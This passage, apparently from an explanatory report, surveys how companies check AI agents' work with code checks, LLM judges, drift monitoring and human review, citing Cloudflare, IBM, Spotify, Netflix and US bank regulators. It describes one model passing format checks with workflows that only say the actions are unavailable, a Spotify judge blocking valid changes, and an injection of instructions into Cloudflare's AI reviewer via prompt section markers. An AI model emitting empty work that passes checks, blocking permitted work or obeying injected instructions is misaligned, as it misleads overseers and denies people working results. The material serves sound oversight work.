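Developers can force an approval, and did so for 288 changes (0.6%). This isn't a false rejection rate, because some overrides were probably for urgent fixes, and developers who disagree with a finding can also argue with the AI reviewer or change the code anyway. Cloudflare doesn't report how many bugs the system missed. It says the AI reviewers have trouble with problems such as subtle timing bugs and effects on other systems, and it still uses human reviewers.

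### Valid workflows that don't do the job

A study at IBM shows why a company shouldn't rely on the cheapest check alone. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that turn written requests into automated IT workflows, such as closing a network port, on 29 real requests and two versions of the generating system. Code checked whether each workflow had a valid format, used real components and displayed correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made 1,044 judgments of whether valid workflows did what the user wanted. A request counted as satisfied if at least two of three workflows passed.

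With the newer version, 97.8% of gpt-oss-120b's workflows were valid, the highest share of any model, but by the judge's measure it satisfied only 6.9% of the requests. It often produced a workflow containing only a comment that the necessary actions were unavailable. Llama 4 Maverick satisfied the most requests, 55.2%, and took 34 seconds and cost about 2 cents per workflow.

The upgrade raised gpt-oss-120b's share of valid workflows from 82.8% to 97.8% but lowered the share of requests it satisfied from 24.1% to 6.9%. A company that monitored only the code check would have seen a clear improvement. Wrenn and colleagues haven't yet compared the judge with experts, and newer models would probably do better. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the gap between the two checks. They conclude that people still need to review workflows before running them.

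### Judges that slow the work down

A judge can also remain in use after it stops being useful. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a judge that ran after all the other checks and compared each code change with the original instructions. Across thousands of agent sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter, and the agent then corrected itself in half of those cases. Spotify had not yet measured the judge's accuracy.

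Spotify had removed the judge by March 2026, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers. The judge had blocked valid changes, and as models improved, telling the agent to verify its own work proved sufficient. Builds and tests still had to pass before a change reached a developer. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how many bad changes the judge had been catching, though removing it may well have been right. The company now merges 1,000 agent-written changes every 10 days, and human review has become the bottleneck.

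OpenHands, which sells coding agents, reports better results. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith describe a small model that scores an agent's run before the agent submits any code. A second agent then reviews the code, and a third runs the software. High-risk changes go to a person. After the company introduced the reviewing agent on one of its projects, the average time to merge a change fell by 58%. Other things may have changed over the same months, and OpenHands has a commercial interest in the result.

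### Noticing when the judge gets worse

A judge's accuracy can fall even if the company hasn't changed it. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and attributes it to changes in users' behaviour, company policies or the mix of cases. The judge may also change if the provider updates the model behind it. In either case, the average score may change, and the company has to work out whether the agent or the judge is responsible.

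*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the agent or the work by using a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled. The judge rescores one of these after every few live cases. Since the fixed cases never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. If live scores fall while the fixed ones hold steady, the agent or the work has changed.

Li tested whether rescoring fixed cases could detect a model change by swapping Gemini 3.1 Pro for Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of cases. With 200 fixed cases and one rescored for every five live ones, the method detected the swap in 60 of 60 trials on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 fixed cases and one rescored for every 20 live ones, it detected only 4 of 60 on each. The common practice of repeating a standard statistical test on recent scores raised false alarms in 67 to 75%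 of streams in which nothing had changed. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and the total risk grows when the test is repeated after every new score. Li's method combines evidence over time while limiting that total risk.

Fixed cases don't include new kinds of work, so a company needs fresh labels to tell whether a judge is failing on them. Every week, Netflix compares the judge and each human rater with the raters' majority verdict. An alert goes off if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters score 94%, 92% and 90%, the judge needs at least 88%. If they score 98%, 90% and 76%, it needs only about 66%. The rule sensibly allows for hard cases, but it can also miss a poor judge when the raters are inconsistent, so a company might add a fixed minimum.

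No alert went off during Netflix's five-week test, but the weekly reviews found texts that met every required criterion and still read oddly, which no agreement score would have revealed. Netflix's experts then changed the written guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

What a company should relabel depends on what has changed.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New judge model or prompt | Run it on the stored labelled cases before release, and keep the old version for rollback |
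| New version of the agent | Label a fresh random sample, because the judge's error rates may differ |
| Refund period cut from 30 days to 14 | Relabel stored cases with requests from day 15 to day 30 |
| New type of task | Have people check every run until there are enough labels to set a threshold |
| Alert from the audits | Read the disagreements first, then correct the criteria, the labels or the judge |

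### Confidential data and records

Full trajectories include customers' names, messages and payment details, and if an outside provider runs the judge, that data leaves the company. Code checks can run on the company's own systems, which is another reason to put them first. For the judge, the company can replace names and card numbers with placeholders and send only the fields that the criteria need. It should then remeasure the error rates, because these changes can remove information the judge needs, such as the delivery date used to check whether a refund was on time.

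The material can also contain instructions aimed at the judge. Cloudflare found that a developer could insert new instructions by typing the prompt's section markers into the description of a code change. Its system now strips out those markers. A customer could try something similar in a refund request.

For each verdict, the company should record the run, the evidence the verifier saw, the versions of the model, prompt and policy, the score and threshold, and any human decision with its reason. An auditor can use these records to reconstruct why a refund was approved and test whether the current verifier would still approve it. To protect customers' data, the company can delete message texts after a set period and keep the verdict with a reference to the order.

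### What bank regulators expect

Legal duties depend on the country and the industry. In US banking, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced their guidance on managing the risks of models in April 2026, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

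The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to the excluded systems, so each bank has to work out suitable controls itself. For example, a bank that uses a judge model to approve refunds has to justify its controls and can't simply follow the model guidance.

Examiners now have more specific material. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI. In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that covers human oversight, testing, performance monitoring, privacy, records and independent challenge. According to Newsroom America, the framework is a resource for examiners, not new expectations for banks. A bank would still do well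 to prepare answers on each of these subjects.

Having a person at the end of the sequence doesn't guarantee real oversight. When the annotators who saw the Universal Verifier's verdicts changed their labels, they almost always changed them to match, and a reviewer with 50 flags to clear in a day may defer to the judge in the same way. The company can have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the judge's, and mix in cases with known answers to measure how often reviewers catch a fault.
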